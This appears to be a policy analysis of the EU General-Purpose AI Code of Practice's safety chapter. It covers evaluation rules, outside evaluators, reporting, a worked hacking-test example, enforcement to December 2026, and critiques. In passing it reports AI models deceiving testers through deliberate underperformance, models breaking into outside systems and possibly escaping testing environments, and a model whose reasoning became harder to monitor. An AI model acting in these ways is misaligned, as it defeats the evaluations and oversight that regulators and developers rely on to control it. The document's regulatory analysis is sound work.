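| The dangers | Four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Any other systemic risk that the developer identifies from current information |
| The test | A full assessment before release, including some open-ended testing | Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" |
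| The settings | Elicitation that at least matches what relevant attackers could do and how customers will use the model | The techniques and tools needed to achieve this |
| The reporting | An unredacted report to the AI Office with all relevant results and the methods behind them | Updates when new abilities or better methods undermine the report |
| The tester | Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions | "Adequate" access, information and time |

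The Code's list of dangers has held up well so far. It included cyberattacks in July 2025, when Anthropic's proposed list for legislation did not. Unlike Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, it has no separate entry for automated AI research, but its entry on loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models.

The Code names no specific tests, which keeps it from locking in outdated ones. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". This goes beyond best practice, which means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at a given time. A harness that met the standard in July 2025 may therefore fall short in December 2026, even if the Code's text hasn't changed.

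Many other clauses depend on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines broadly enough to cover best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. For an outside evaluator, appropriate access could mean sending the model questions as a customer does, or examining its internal workings.

The Code also contains a few fixed numbers. For example, developers must normally update the report on each of their most capable models every six months. METR's latest estimate is that the length of the tasks models can complete more than triples in that time. The Code partly allows for this by also requiring an update when developers have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. One of the reasons it lists is a material improvement in evaluation methods.

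The chapter has no timetable for its own revision. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code, but the final chapter does not. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews "as appropriate". The chairs also asked the office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops, so terms whose meaning changes with the technology depend on the office to define them.

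### Elicitation, outside evaluators and the report

Signatories must use methods that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as deliberate underperformance. The Code's examples include more computing time, better harnesses and tools, and further training the model for the test. This provides a single standard for checking every developer's methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the clause with what eight developers had reported. For example, Anthropic had reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests.

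Outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. The developer still chooses them, but it must explain its choice to the AI Office. It must also give them enough time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must have no other reason to think it is more dangerous. Because the developer chooses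 the benchmarks, a poor choice could hide an improvement that an outside evaluator might have found.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections go beyond the twelve company frameworks in the SaferAI study, none of which included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

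The report to the AI Office must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with the tasks, scoring and elicitation behind them. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced, and the office can request more. Random sampling prevents the developer from showing only reassuring answers, but five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats or refuses in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples will show it.

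Developers must submit the report to the AI Office by the time of release, though they can delay it by up to 15 business days if they provide an interim report. They may redact only what national security laws require. The public gets less information, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove commercially sensitive information from it. The AI Office may therefore be able to detect selective reporting that customers and outside researchers can't.

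### One hacking test under the Code

Suppose the company with 40 flawed programs from the opening example has signed the Code. Cyberattacks are on the list of dangers, so the company must address them. Its staff first write scenarios describing who might misuse the model and how. They then define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's abilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. They decide that exploiting 25 of the 40 programs would put the model in a tier that requires stronger safeguards.

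Next, the company must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenarios could. The company wrote those scenarios, so its choice of attacker affects how demanding this requirement is. If it imagined an amateur with an ordinary subscription, it can justify testing with a plain harness and three attempts per program. A rival that imagined a professional gang would build better tools and allow ten attempts.

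The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. If a model has a 20% chance of exploiting any given program on each independent attempt, it will exploit about 20 of the 40 programs with three attempts at each and about 36 with ten. The first company reports that its model is below the threshold of 25, while the rival reports that an equally capable model is far above it, and each can argue that it followed the Code.

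The developer makes these choices at each stage:

| Stage | Choices that stay with the developer |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | How many to write, in what detail, and which attackers to consider |
| Thresholds | The score that marks each tier, the safeguards that follow, and the size of the safety margin |
| Test | The type of test, the programs in it, and when to run lighter tests during development |
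| Elicitation | The version of the model, harness, tools, prompts, attempts, token limit and any extra training |
| Scoring | How to treat refusals, partial successes and faulty tasks |
| Outside evaluators | Whom to appoint, how much access is adequate, and whether an exception applies |
| Decision | How to weigh conflicting results, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Reporting | Which results are relevant, and what to leave out of any public summary |
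| After release | Whether new tools or methods weaken the report enough to require an early update |

The Code limits most of these choices with words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art". Developers must also record their key decisions and be able to justify their methods if the AI Office asks. A developer that assumes an amateur attacker can keep that assumption unless the office objects that it is too weak.

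### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

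The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the chairs' estimate of 5 to 15 companies is right, the unit has between two and seven people per company. They must read reports that may run to hundreds of pages, in addition to running any tests of their own.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de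 sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor released models. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned incidents that summer in which the companies' models broke into outside systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the office had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred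 and how they had changed their risk assessments. By early December the Commission had apparently not announced any fines, restrictions on models or evaluation results of its own.

The Act may not cover all of these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a testing environment. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts also questioned how far the Commission's powers extend. Signatories to the Code have agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is only one way to comply with the Act, so it can't give the Commission powers that the Act doesn't contain.

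### What nobody can yet know about its effect

Four months of enforcement is too short a period to show whether the Code improves evaluations, and most of the relevant evidence is in reports that only the AI Office sees in full. Even if public model reports became more detailed in 2026, the cause could be California's law, which took effect in January, rather than the Code. Comparing signatories with other developers wouldn't isolate the Code's effect either, because both groups are small and the more careful companies may have been more willing to sign.

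The Code's clearest known effect on company practice is that Microsoft switched to reviewing its framework less often, a small change in the wrong direction. The AI Office could learn much more by comparing the reports it receives, for example to check whether developers now test with more attempts and better tools than in 2025. It could publish the results without naming companies.

### Objections from companies and from supporters of stricter rules

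Companies that commented on earlier drafts objected to the cost and rigidity of the rules. They argued that assessments every six months would take safety engineers away from useful work to produce redundant documents. They also said the drafts went far beyond current norms by requiring companies to give outside evaluators time, computing budgets and broad access.

The complaint about cost is partly justified. A developer that spends 20 business days advertising for evaluators and then gives them the suggested 20 days to test needs about eight weeks, though it can start the search before the model is finished. The final text requires a review of the framework every twelve months but keeps the six-monthly reports on the most capable models. There are exceptions, such as for a model whose abilities and tendencies haven't changed. Small companies may submit less detailed reports.

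The complaint about rigidity is much weaker, because the final Code does not prescribe any test or pass mark. The Act allows codes to include key performance indicators, which measure whether a company has met its commitments, but the drafters had dropped them by the third draft. A company can also use a different method if it can show that the result is as safe.

Others find the Code too loose or too weakly enforced. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, welcomed the requirement for outside evaluations but wanted later versions to give more detailed guidance and stronger legal protection for evaluators. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the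 EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training. Uuk (2026) had already described criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

### Martino Lena's list of choices

Martino Lena argues that even good access to information wouldn't be enough, because the Code lets developers define what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can comply while disclosing little. For example, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. More tests alone couldn't have settled whether the release was acceptable, because that also depends on how much uncertainty society should tolerate.

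However, Martino Lena considers it "overly optimistic" to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. Lena proposes that the next revision of the Code instead put the AI Office in charge of the list of judgement calls, which would run from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Developers would also state the principle behind each choice. The office could then see which positions are common and which companies regularly depart from them, and challenge those companies' choices. It could draw up a first version from public documents without waiting for the companies.

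In the hacking example, one company would have to disclose its amateur attacker and three attempts in the same place as its rival disclosed a professional gang and ten attempts. The office would see at once why the scores differ, but it couldn't be sure what the first model would score under the rival's conditions unless someone reran the test. The list would make choices visible without setting a minimum, so a company could disclose a poor choice and keep it. Like other reporting duties, the list would go out of date slowly.

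### Whether "state of the art" can set a minimum

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in 2025 as a minimum standard of practice. It can serve as one in extreme cases. For example, a developer that tested only a version of its model trained to refuse harmful requests, with one prompt and no tools, would fall short of the standard on any reasonable reading, and the AI Office could prove it from the developer's own report. Courts apply a similarly open standard when they judge a doctor by what competent colleagues would have done. But courts can draw on a large profession, published guidelines and expert witnesses, while the AI Office can look to perhaps a dozen companies, whose methods are partly secret.

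Best practice alone would be a weak minimum, because it depends on what developers accept, and they could all accept too little. The state of the art also includes outside research, so a better method from METR or a university can raise the standard for everyone. A developer can still argue that the new method is unproven or doesn't suit its model, and if nobody has specified the standard, the developer most willing to make such arguments will be held to the lowest standard.

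An unspecified standard can't make evaluations comparable, because two companies can both work at the forefront of research while using different tasks, tools and thresholds. The Act's phrase "standardised protocols" suggests that legislators wanted something more specific.

Writing such protocols takes time. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards by April 2025 for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions, but they missed the deadline. The EU has since postponed many of the duties under those rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Torchio and Goodger (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that the Code is meant to help companies comply while outside bodies write standards for general-purpose models too. Those standards could take just as long, and a specific hacking test might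 be obsolete before a committee approved it.

Official guidance is faster but still slow compared with AI development. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which explains how to interpret the Code's rules about who manages risk inside a company and includes a detailed checklist. It came more than fifteen months after the Code and covers one of its ten commitments. That delay is acceptable for guidance on management structures but too long for instructions on elicitation.

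The AI Office could instead publish a dated reference test for each of the four dangers, with minimum settings, and replace each test every few months. Developers could still use better methods, but the office would also expect the reference result, and it could run the test itself if a developer refused. The two companies in the hacking example would then each report at least one score from the same programs with the same number of attempts.
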